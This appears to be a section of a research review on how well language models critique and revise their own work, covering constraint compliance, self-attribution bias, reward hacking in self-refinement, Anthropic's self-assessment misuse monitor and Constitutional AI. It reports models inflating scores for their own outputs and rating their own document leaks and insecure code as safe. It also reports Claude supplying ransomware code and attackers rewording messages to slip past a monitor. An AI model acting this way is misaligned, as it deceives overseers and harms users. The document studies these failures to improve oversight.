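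Models are much worse at following prohibitions that go against their habits. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, ran 247 tests in which one model call designed a program, another wrote the code and a third audited it. A script then checked each program against its six constraints. The code met 99.8% of ordinary constraints but 90.5% of those that required the model to avoid its usual approach.

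Most of the violations concerned web page styling. Models tend to write styles directly into a page's elements. When told not to, they still did so in 19 of 21 programs, and when told to keep styles in a particular kind of separate file, they failed in 17 of 21. Writing the constraints in the prompt as short tags or as full sentences made no detectable difference, so rewording a rule may not be enough to overcome a tendency like this.

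In a follow-up with one model, Tang tested eight other constraints that went against common practice in Python. The model always followed seven of them. The eighth banned urllib, a standard library for working with web addresses, and the model broke that rule in all nine programs. It used the permitted alternative to connect to a server but still imported part of urllib to split up the address. How hard a constraint is to follow therefore depends on the habit it goes against, and a ban on a whole library may be easier to break by accident.

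### Stating a rule correctly and still breaking it

Tang reports that models restated constraints correctly in their plans and then violated them in the code. *Models Recall What They Violate* similarly reports that models listed constraints they had broken and marked them as satisfied. Asking a model to repeat the rules before it reviews a draft therefore does not show whether the draft obeys them.

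Tang also concludes that models overestimate their compliance, but the evidence for this is weak. The auditing model marked 96.3% of constraints as met, and the script marked 95.0%. Where they disagreed, the model was more lenient in 29 cases and stricter in 11.

However, the script's figure appears to predate Tang's corrections. The original script counted 73 violations in 1,482 checks, or 95.1% compliance. Tang found that 26 of those violations were scoring errors, and removing them raised compliance to 96.8%, slightly higher than the auditor's estimate. Many of the 29 "lenient" verdicts may therefore have been correct. A separate set of self-reports from DeepSeek had seemed to show a much larger gap, but Tang discarded it because a technical fault had produced identical files for different tasks.

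### Exceptions, conflicts and priorities

Wen and colleagues also compared simple constraints with chains, in which one requirement follows from another, and selections, in which the right action depends on a condition. Judges were less accurate on chains and selections. The shop's refund rule is a selection. To check an email against it, a reviewer has to establish when the customer reported the fault and whether the furniture was made to order, then compare the email with the right branch of the rule. An error at any step gives a wrong verdict, even though correcting the email by changing "refund" to "repair" is easy.

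Self-review can also miss rules in the system prompt, where a business usually puts standing instructions that should take priority over the user's requests. If a customer writes, "Just tell me it'll be fixed by Friday," a reviewer that checks only whether the reply satisfies the customer would approve an invented repair date.

Wen and colleagues tested whether judges could rank answers correctly in such cases. They measured agreement with human rankings as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A checklist lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score on single-turn instructions from 0.40 to 0.36 but raised its score on instructions with a system prompt from 0.21 to 0.42. Other strong judges showed a similar pattern. A checklist may help because each item states what the answer must do, so the judge doesn't have to work out which instruction takes priority. But it does not always solve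 the problem. The researchers traced an unexpected drop in accuracy on some short conversations to judges that confused the priority of system and user prompts.

Some rules conflict, so no revision can satisfy all of them. In one of Tang's tasks, one constraint required a kind of style file that had to be separate from the program, while another required everything to be in a single file. A self-critique loop might fix one violation, create the other, and continue until it runs out of rounds.

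Models do not reliably notice such conflicts in advance. *CCTU*, a test of tool-using agents, had Qwen3-32B write constraints for 200 tasks and then check them for inconsistencies. People still had to revise 44 of the tasks. One task required the whole answer to be a valid object in JSON, a structured data format, but also to end with a period, which would make the JSON invalid. Another allowed only one use of a tool that the task required twice.

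### Rules that span several steps

Agents have to follow some rules over a whole sequence of actions. *CCTU* covers 12 types of constraint in four groups:

- **Resources:** how many rounds the agent may take, how many tool calls it may make, and how often it may use a particular tool.
- **Behaviour:** which tools the agent must use before others, which it must use together, and how many it may use at once.
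- **Tools:** which tools and settings exist, which settings are required, and what type of value each takes.
- **Response:** the length, format and content of the final answer.

The tasks averaged seven types of constraint each. After every step, a program checked the constraints and described any violation in detail. Every model still broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%.

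Violations were most common in the resource and response groups. Agents often made too many tool calls, possibly because training had rewarded them for succeeding by trial and error. In their final answers, they tended to summarise the tools' output and leave out required details. Violations in the tools group were less common, and models corrected them more reliably than violations of behaviour and response constraints.

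Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, o3 only 18.57%, and every other model less than 60%. Since the program had already found the violations, the models failed mainly at repairing them. Resource limits are another problem, because an agent can't take back a tool call the way it can rewrite its final answer. The program ignored calls beyond the total limit and ended the task when the agent exceeded its number of rounds.

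The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved without any violation, and the share it solved when tasks with corrected violations also count. The difference is the share solved only after a violation was corrected.

| Model | Thinking mode on | Thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% → 24.5% | 16.0% → 20.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% → 22.8% | 14.2% → 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% → 34.2% | 15.5% → 34.5% |
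| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% → 20.3% | 10.0% → 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% → 24.8% | 7.0% → 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% → 19.3% | 10.2% → 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% → 18.0% | 6.5% → 17.0% |
| o3 | 8.2% → 11.8% | 8.0% → 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% → 21.3% | 10.7% → 22.7% |

GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding violations. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at recovering from them, and correction more than doubled the share of tasks it solved.

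Seven of the nine models solved more tasks without violations in thinking mode, though some gains were tiny. Kimi K2.5 did worse, and Claude's small loss was within the variation between runs. GPT-5.1 complied better with limits on particular tools in thinking mode but exceeded the total limit more often, perhaps because it planned individual calls more carefully and also explored more.

Thinking also had an uneven effect on repair. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus corrected noticeably more errors with thinking on, while the other models did not improve or got worse. In one example, Seed-2.0-Pro ignored the program's instruction to use certain tools together because it reasoned that it had already used one of them. In another, Claude changed several settings at once after a failed search and never found the right combination. With thinking off, it adjusted its search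 and found the answer.

Rules can also change during a conversation. If a user asks for short answers and later withdraws the request, a reviewer that still enforces it will damage a good answer. Training models to follow constraints can make this problem worse. In *StateWise* (2026), every supervised version of a Llama model went back to following withdrawn constraints about twice as often as the original model.

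### Rules that need judgement

Judges in *IF-RewardBench* had particular trouble judging style and whether an answer suited its situation. The gap between models and people was also widest there. People don't always agree on such rules either, and Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit them. For example, an email can be mostly friendly but slightly accusing in one place, such as where it asks whether the customer had overloaded the drawer.

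Programming has similar rules, such as a requirement that code be readable. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) compared six models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks with one constraint each. On average, the models met 73.6% of constraints such as which programming language or library to use, but only 33.0% of constraints on code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 67.0% of the quality constraints and Qwen3-1.7B met 2.0%. GPT-4-Turbo judged the quality constraints, so those scores also depend on how it grades code quality.

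When an answer failed, the researchers told the model which constraint it had broken and asked for a new version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compliance rose from 63.0% to 71.2% after one revision and 83.4% after four, and GPT-4o's rose from 62.1% to 70.6% and 78.6%. Both models fixed about 22% of their failures in the first revision. These figures combine all kinds of constraint. Identifying the broken constraint gives a model almost everything it needs to correct a variable name, but correcting poor readability still requires guessing what the judge found unclear.

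## Does a model repeat and approve its own errors?

A model that reviews its own answers approves some of its own errors, partly because it favours its own text. In several experiments, models missed faults in their own turn of a conversation that they caught when the same text arrived in a user's message. Reviewing the answer in a fresh session can reduce that bias. It helps much less when the model misread the rule, because a new session of the same model will probably misread it again.

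### Three causes of false approval

A false approval is a verdict that an answer complies when it does not. When reviewing the desk email, the model wrongly assumed that the desk was made to order because the customer had chosen its colour. If it had made that mistake while drafting, it would have offered a repair instead of a refund, and its review would probably have approved the offer. This is shared ignorance, in which the writer and the reviewer have the same gaps in what they know, regardless of who the reviewer thinks wrote the email. A clearer rule or a reviewer with different gaps would help.

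A model's bias towards its own text is a separate problem. In this case, the model can apply the rule and would find the violation in someone else's email, but misses it in its own. Hiding the draft's source from the model should help.

False approvals can also build up over several rounds. Revising a draft until the model's own review approves it optimises for that approval, so the final draft may still break the rules. For example, a revision might add a confident phrase such as "in line with our policy on made-to-order furniture" to an email, which then passes review even though the offer is still wrong.

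### What a second approval is worth

Repeated approval is weak evidence of compliance when each review has the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 emails, and 200 of them break the refund rule. A review misses 40% of the violations and never flags a correct email. After one review, 80 of the 880 approved emails, or 9.1%, still break the rule.

If a second review makes its mistakes independently, it misses 40% of those 80 violations, which leaves 32. But suppose that 60 of the 200 violations come from a misreading that every review repeats, and that each review misses one in seven of the other 140. A single review still misses 60 + 20 = 80, but a second review catches only about 17 of those, which leaves about 63.

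| Approvals in a row | Bad emails left, independent mistakes | Share of approved emails | Bad emails left, shared misreading | Share of approved emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| One | 80 | 9.1% | 80 | 9.1% |
| Two | 32 | 3.8% | 63 | 7.3% |
| Three | 13 | 1.6% | 60 | 7.0% |

The first approval raises the odds that an email complies from 4 to 1 to 10 to 1. A second approval raises them to 25 to 1 if the mistakes are independent, but only to about 13 to 1 with the shared misreading. In that case, further approvals can never raise the odds above 13.3 to 1.

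Measuring a reviewer's miss rate once therefore doesn't show how many violations several reviews will catch together, because that depends on whether the reviews miss the same ones.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

To tell whether a model misses its own errors because it can't recognise them or because it favours its own text, an experiment has to keep the error the same and change only where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this by putting the error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, the model objected when a user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3, but when its own reply began with that answer, it stopped without correcting it.

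Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. A value of zero means the model does equally well in both cases.

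Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with faulty solutions that language models had produced. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The blind spot averaged 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, such as logic and object tracking.

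The models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of these errors, because when Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, with each model's reasoning counterpart for comparison.

| Model without reasoning | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
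| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (thinking mode) |

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. That may explain why the same word did not help Qwen3-14B on SpecBench, where it was already in thinking mode.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical answer in ordinary collections of example answers contains no words that mark a change of course, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical answer in collections written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

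The model's internal activity also differed between the two conditions. Tsui measured the average difference in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted it from their activity while they processed an error in their own reply. The models then corrected more of these errors. "Wait" hardly changed this part of their activity, so it probably works in a different way. A later paper, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), offers a mathematical explanation for the blind spot.

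The 64.5% figure doesn't predict how a self-critique loop will perform, because the models only had to continue a reply, not review it. The inserted errors were also not the models' own, and many were ones the models would never have made.

Tsui's results for models' natural mistakes are more relevant and much less dramatic. When Tsui moved a model's real errors into the user's message, the model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. It could have caught these in its own output but did not. The other 89% to 96% are ambiguous, because the model may not have known better or may have failed to use what it knew even when the error seemed to come from a user. The result suggests that shared ignorance accounts for more natural errors than favouritism does, at least in Tsui's mathematical and factual questions.

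### The same action, judged as one's own

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models for explicit verdicts on their own work, which is closer to what happens in a review loop. The bias in the title is a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

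The researchers compared three ways of asking for a rating:

- **Fresh context:** the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Previous turn:** the model acts, and the user then asks it to rate what it did.
- **Same turn:** the model acts and gives the rating in a single reply.

The researchers applied these to four kinds of task. In one, models repaired faults in real software and rated whether their repair was correct, and the software's own tests then determined whether it was. In another, comments planted in the code encouraged the model to write insecure code, and the researchers kept only the cases where it did. The other two covered risky actions on a computer, such as responding to scam emails or forwarding confidential documents.

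For the software repairs, they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated correct from incorrect code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and random ratings score 0.5.

| Who rated GPT-5's repairs | Fresh context | Previous turn | Same turn |
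|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 when it rated its work in the same reply. Most of the change came from higher ratings for incorrect code, an error that leads to false approval. These figures are for one model in one setting, not an average over all ten.

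When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same repairs in formats that presented them as its own, it still separated them almost perfectly, so the prompt's layout can't be the whole explanation. Across pairs of models, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code it was rating.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented it as their own.

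Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. In a fresh context, the average rating usually differed by less than half a point out of 10 between prompts that named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. A reviewer prompt that falsely credits the draft to someone else is therefore unlikely to remove the bias if the draft is still in the model's own turn.

Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent effect. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, but Tsui measured whether a model changes course while it is still working on an answer, which reasoning models have learned to do. Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict after the model had finished.

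Not every model showed the bias. In a side experiment, models rated the harmfulness of fixed texts that they had not just written, once neutrally and once as if the texts were their own. In the second case, three of the ten models were more lenient on average and seven were stricter, including Gemma 3 27B, which was stricter by 2.4 points. The tasks were also short, so the results may not carry over to agents that work through long conversations.

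In tests such as *IF-RewardBench*, a model judges ready-made answers, mostly from other models. Khullar and colleagues show that a model can do well on such a test but worse when it judges what it has just written.

### Why familiar text may get better marks

Khullar and colleagues summarize the main findings of older research on self-preference, the tendency of a model to choose its own output over someone else's. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 can recognize its own text and linked this ability to its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues found the same year that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, as their own writing naturally is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that the preference extends to the output of related models.

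Self-preference is harder to interpret than self-attribution bias. If a strong model prefers its own answers to those of a weaker one, it may be right. Comparing verdicts on the same text avoids that problem. A fresh context may not remove self-preference, because the draft is just as predictable to the model in a new session. If familiarity causes the preference, a reviewer from a different model family is a better remedy.

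In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested familiarity more directly by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini rephrase 100 English translations from a separate translation system. Before the rephrasing, GPT-4 and Gemini marked the translations too harshly. Afterwards, all three models marked more generously relative to an automatic quality measure, although the rephrasing had generally made the translations worse.

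### Scores that rise while quality does not

A model's assessment of its own drafts becomes less reliable when a self-critique loop uses it to choose between them. The main experiments on this effect are from 2024 and used models from 2023.

Xu and colleagues had six models refine their own translations, answers to mathematics problems and texts that had to include prescribed words. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. They measured bias as the average of the model's score minus the true score, so a positive value means the model overrated its work.

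One graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba per model at the start and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0. The table compares the models' scores with the student's:

| Model | Overrated at the start by | Overrated after ten rounds by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

The student's marks did not measurably improve in any of the three. In one example, a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic came out as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 and the human marker both gave it −11. After two revisions, which changed little more than the opening word and the final verb, GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0, but the human marker still gave it −11. By an automatic measure, the models' texts became more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds,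 but they did not become more accurate.

The task closest to following written guidelines was writing text that included prescribed words, much like the task in the Self-Refine study. A program checked the results. The models' estimates of their own coverage rose much faster than true coverage, which stopped improving after about five rounds. GPT-4 was initially more biased than the weaker models. About 40% of its first texts already contained every word, compared with about 2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and one or two missing words are harder to notice than a dozen.

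The selection rule alone causes some inflation in a model's scores of its own work. If those scores contain random errors, keeping the higher-scoring version tends to favour versions the model has overrated. Xu and colleagues also had models write up to 32 translations and pick the best by their own score, with no critique or revision. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points, and the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9.

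The same thing can happen with pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a draft breaks a rule that the model never fixes, and each review has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. A loop that stops at the first approval has a 20% chance of passing the draft after one review. After five independent reviews, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the reviews always make the same mistakes, it stays at 20%. Independent mistakes make a wrong approval more likely when one pass is enough, but less likely when the draft has to pass several reviews.

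Better feedback reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's feedback with that of a program that had access to a correct translation and reported the place, kind and severity of each error. All three models they tested then improved from round to round. In the example with the mice, the human rating of GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −1 after two revisions. Bias was also less of a problem in a larger model. It levelled off after the fifth round in Llama 2 70B but kept growing in the two smaller versions.

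### When the writer and the judge share a conversation

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem with human judges. One model edited and marked 23 college application essays, using a written rubric with sections on grammar, depth, detail and style. After five rounds of editing, people used the same rubric to mark every version without knowing its history, with three people marking each essay.

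GPT-3.5's marks for its own work rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only in the grammar and punctuation section. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and people also gave better marks to the later versions it wrote.

The researchers suspected that the writer and the judge misread the rubric in the same way because they were the same model. But when they had GPT-3.5 mark each essay separately, without the earlier drafts and feedback, its marks stayed close to the human ones. A simple misreading of the rubric would have affected those marks too, so the shared conversation must have contributed.

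A further comparison, which varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see, supports this. When both saw the same rounds, the judge's marks diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per condition, a smaller gap may have remained.

Khullar and colleagues found a similar effect of the shared conversation in models from 2025, but for single verdicts rather than over a series of rounds. Their results make it plausible that newer models also inflate their scores in a long loop, but don't show by how much.

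### Does a fresh session solve the problem?

If the conversation causes much of the bias, moving the review to a new session is an obvious remedy. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, such as a wrong number or a contradiction. Song compared four kinds of review in three runs each.

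The table gives F1 (the score the DeCRIM study used for its critics), the share of findings that matched a planted error, and the share of planted errors the review found.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 | Findings that were real | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The piece only | 28.6 | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Same session, one review | The full conversation | 27.1 | 26.2% | 28.3% |
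| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the piece | 23.8 | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7 | 21.0% | 22.7% |

Review in a fresh session was significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). It was not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or than review in a fresh session that included the original request (p = 0.057).

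The paper's first version reported an advantage over all three. Song later rechecked the records and found that 92% of the findings in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those findings might not have been the model's real output, so Song excluded that run. All three comparisons would have been significant if the run had been included.

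The remaining evidence is also weak. The records contain no raw output from the model, so the other runs are unverified too. Results varied greatly between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2, 25.0 and 23.7, and it ranked first only in the first run. In the third, it tied with the second same-session review, but that comparison is also flawed because the two reviews were in different languages. Every method missed most of the errors, and the fresh session found only 40% of the critical ones.

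The planted errors limit what the test can show in two ways. The model didn't make them, and self-attribution bias is usually much weaker for errors made by others, so the test may underestimate the value of a fresh session. But planted errors also don't come from the model's own misunderstandings, so the test leaves out errors that a fresh session can't be expected to fix because it shares those misunderstandings.

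The software repairs in the study of self-attribution bias are stronger evidence for reviewing in a fresh context, because GPT-5 had written the code itself and tests determined which repairs were correct. But a fresh context only helps with compliance if it includes what the reviewer needs, such as the furniture shop's rules and the order record.

### A model that reports on its own conversations

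Anthropic has had good results with a method that seems to conflict with this evidence. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the company has used since June 2026 to find people who misuse Claude. After each reply, the same model receives a short instruction, in the same conversation, to assess the safety of the exchange. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It is also the follow-up format that lowered GPT-5's AUROC to 0.92.

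On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of those the classifier had passed. Because the classifier is a prompted model, these figures measure agreement with it rather than accuracy against human verdicts.

This doesn't contradict the other findings, mainly because the assessment is mostly about the user. It covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. Only one item, whether Claude refused, is about Claude's own conduct, and that is usually plain from the text. It doesn't cover whether the reply broke a rule about length, refunds or tone. In Tsui's terms, the harmful request is an external error, which models are good at catching.

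The model was also trained specifically for this task. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate assessments. An ordinary model asked to review itself has not had this training. Model size also mattered. In a comparison of four models at the same false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of the harmful conversations and the largest 96%.

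With this method, a model can still report its own misconduct straight after it happens. Another report from the same site, 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), describes an example that Anthropic published. A user asked for a program that encrypts folders, supposedly for a security exercise. The user then asked for the program to delete the originals, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers, and Claude supplied the code. In its assessment, Claude classified the conversation as ransomware, gave it the highest priority, 10, and recorded that it had not refused.

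Reviewing an answer can therefore bring out knowledge that the model had but did not use when answering. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports the same gap on a larger scale. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. In cases like these the model can recognize the problem, so a separate question about compliance has a real chance of catching the violation.

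The method did much worse when its verdict could influence the next attempt. 凤凰网 reports that using it to block attacks as they happened lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who sees which message triggers a block can keep rewording it until it passes. Anthropic therefore keeps the verdicts hidden and analyses them afterwards. A self-critique loop can't hide its verdicts, because the writer needs the critique to revise.

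## Can a model be made a better critic of its own work?

Training can make a model a better critic, most reliably when something other than the model decides which critiques and revisions are right. Adding levels of criticism, where one critique judges another, has helped people more than models. Training a model on its own unchecked revisions can make its work worse, because any rule it misreads during review then shapes its first drafts too.

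### Judging a critique instead of an answer

The idea of critiquing critiques began as a way to supervise models whose work is hard to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They also asked people to write summaries with a well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time when shown eight critiques from the model, and 27% without them. The share of the reviewers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), so they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

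The models could often tell that a summary was poor without being able to name what was wrong with it, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. Only the larger models could improve their own summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggested training "critiquers of critiquers" as a next step.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at each further level. For example, someone who reviews a critique of a long proof can start from the steps it picked out instead of searching the whole proof for weak ones. If the hypothesis is right, people who can't judge a strong model's answer may still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

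In their procedure, a critic reads two answers to a question, explains which, if either, is right, and gives a final answer. A second-level critic reads two such critiques along with the original answers and does the same. A second-level critique therefore takes about as much work as five separate answers, so the researchers compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort.

The first experiment used only people, 32 graduates who mostly worked as data annotators. Each task had 64 multiple-choice questions:

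| Task | Single answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques beat a vote among answers on every task, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. But they beat a vote among ordinary critiques by at most 4 points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first level of criticism. The researchers also tried a third level on English reading and mathematics, where it beat the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 and 2.6 points.

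Participants did more than count opinions. In mathematics, critiques of critiques reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for taking the most common answer from the earlier stages. Participants were also more confident when critiquing critiques than when answering directly, and they took less time on four of the five tasks.

### People overseeing a stronger model

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and critiques, and people made the final judgement. The questions were harder, and the models did better on them than the people did:

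| Model and task | Person alone | Model alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| 72B, mathematics | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| 7B, English | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| 72B, English | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

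People who judged the model's answers were more accurate than people or the model working alone in all four cases. Seeing the model's critiques improved their accuracy further in three cases, but adding critiques of those critiques lowered it in three. There were so few questions that many of these differences could be due to chance.

The choice of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues left out any question that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model's answers sometimes disagreed, which helps a reader find possible errors. If a model misreads a rule the same way every time, the reader has no such disagreements to check.

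### Models criticising critiques

Models benefited much less from the extra levels of critique. On five sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge, critiques at all three levels generally did not match the accuracy of the models' first answers.

The researchers did find gains on harder questions, which the model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time. On the harder mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 14B's score rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with a critique, 35.2% at the second level and 35.9% at the third. On questions about common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, then fell to 34.7% at the second level. These gains don't show that the loop would help overall, because the results leave out the questions a model usually gets right, and those contain most of the correct answers that a critique could make wrong.

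A breakdown of the critics' verdicts suggests why they struggled. When Qwen received one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both were wrong, it gave a correct answer 1.1% of the time. The figures at the second level were almost the same, at 55.7% and 1.6%. These were fairly small models from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

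All of these tasks had one right answer, and none involved written guidelines. For compliance, a critique of a critique would probably catch false alarms more easily than missed violations. In the desk email example, the critique wrongly objected to the refund because the customer had chosen the colour. A second reviewer could reject that objection by checking one line of the order record. But the critique also missed that the email was over the word limit, and to catch that, the reviewer would have to count the words again.

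Judging critiques has been more useful in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a model that checks mathematical proofs, called a verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that experts rated the verifier's analyses, and that the developers used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that scores such analyses automatically. They then trained the verifier with this reward:

reward = format score × accuracy of the proof's mark × meta-verifier's score

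Because the reward's terms are multiplied together, a verifier that gives the right mark for invented reasons receives little reward. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its marks stayed the same. The meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied part of the reward. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a stricter judge, which compares each critique with errors that experts have identified.

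### How Constitutional AI turns critiques into training data

Training can also move the benefit of self-critique into the first draft. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-critique to train Anthropic's models to give less harmful answers. Their "constitution" consisted of 16 short principles about harm, many of them similar. The first stage works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke harm. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
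2. A program picks one of the principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer on that basis. The model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, and now advises against the break-in.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. The developers train a fresh model on the original requests paired with the revised answers. They leave out the critiques and mix in ordinary helpful answers so that the model stays useful.

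The critique and revision loop produced more than 700,000 revisions from about 183,000 harmful requests. The trained model gives the improved kind of answer without going through the loop.

In the second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each request. A feedback model compares them using one principle and picks the less harmful one. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rated answers more likely. People still supply the preferences about helpfulness.

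After the first stage alone, crowdworkers found the model more harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm, but after the second stage they found it less harmful. Much of the success of Constitutional AI therefore came from choosing between answers, which is a different task from criticising and revising one.

### More revisions, and revisions without a critique

Bai and colleagues scored each revision with a separate preference model trained on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell. When they read the revisions, they found that the first removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious. They also warned that the preference model's scores are less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions scored.

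They then skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly. Including the critique made small models' revisions noticeably less harmful but hardly affected those of large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were usually less harmful anyway. The request to remove harmful content may have been enough by itself. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

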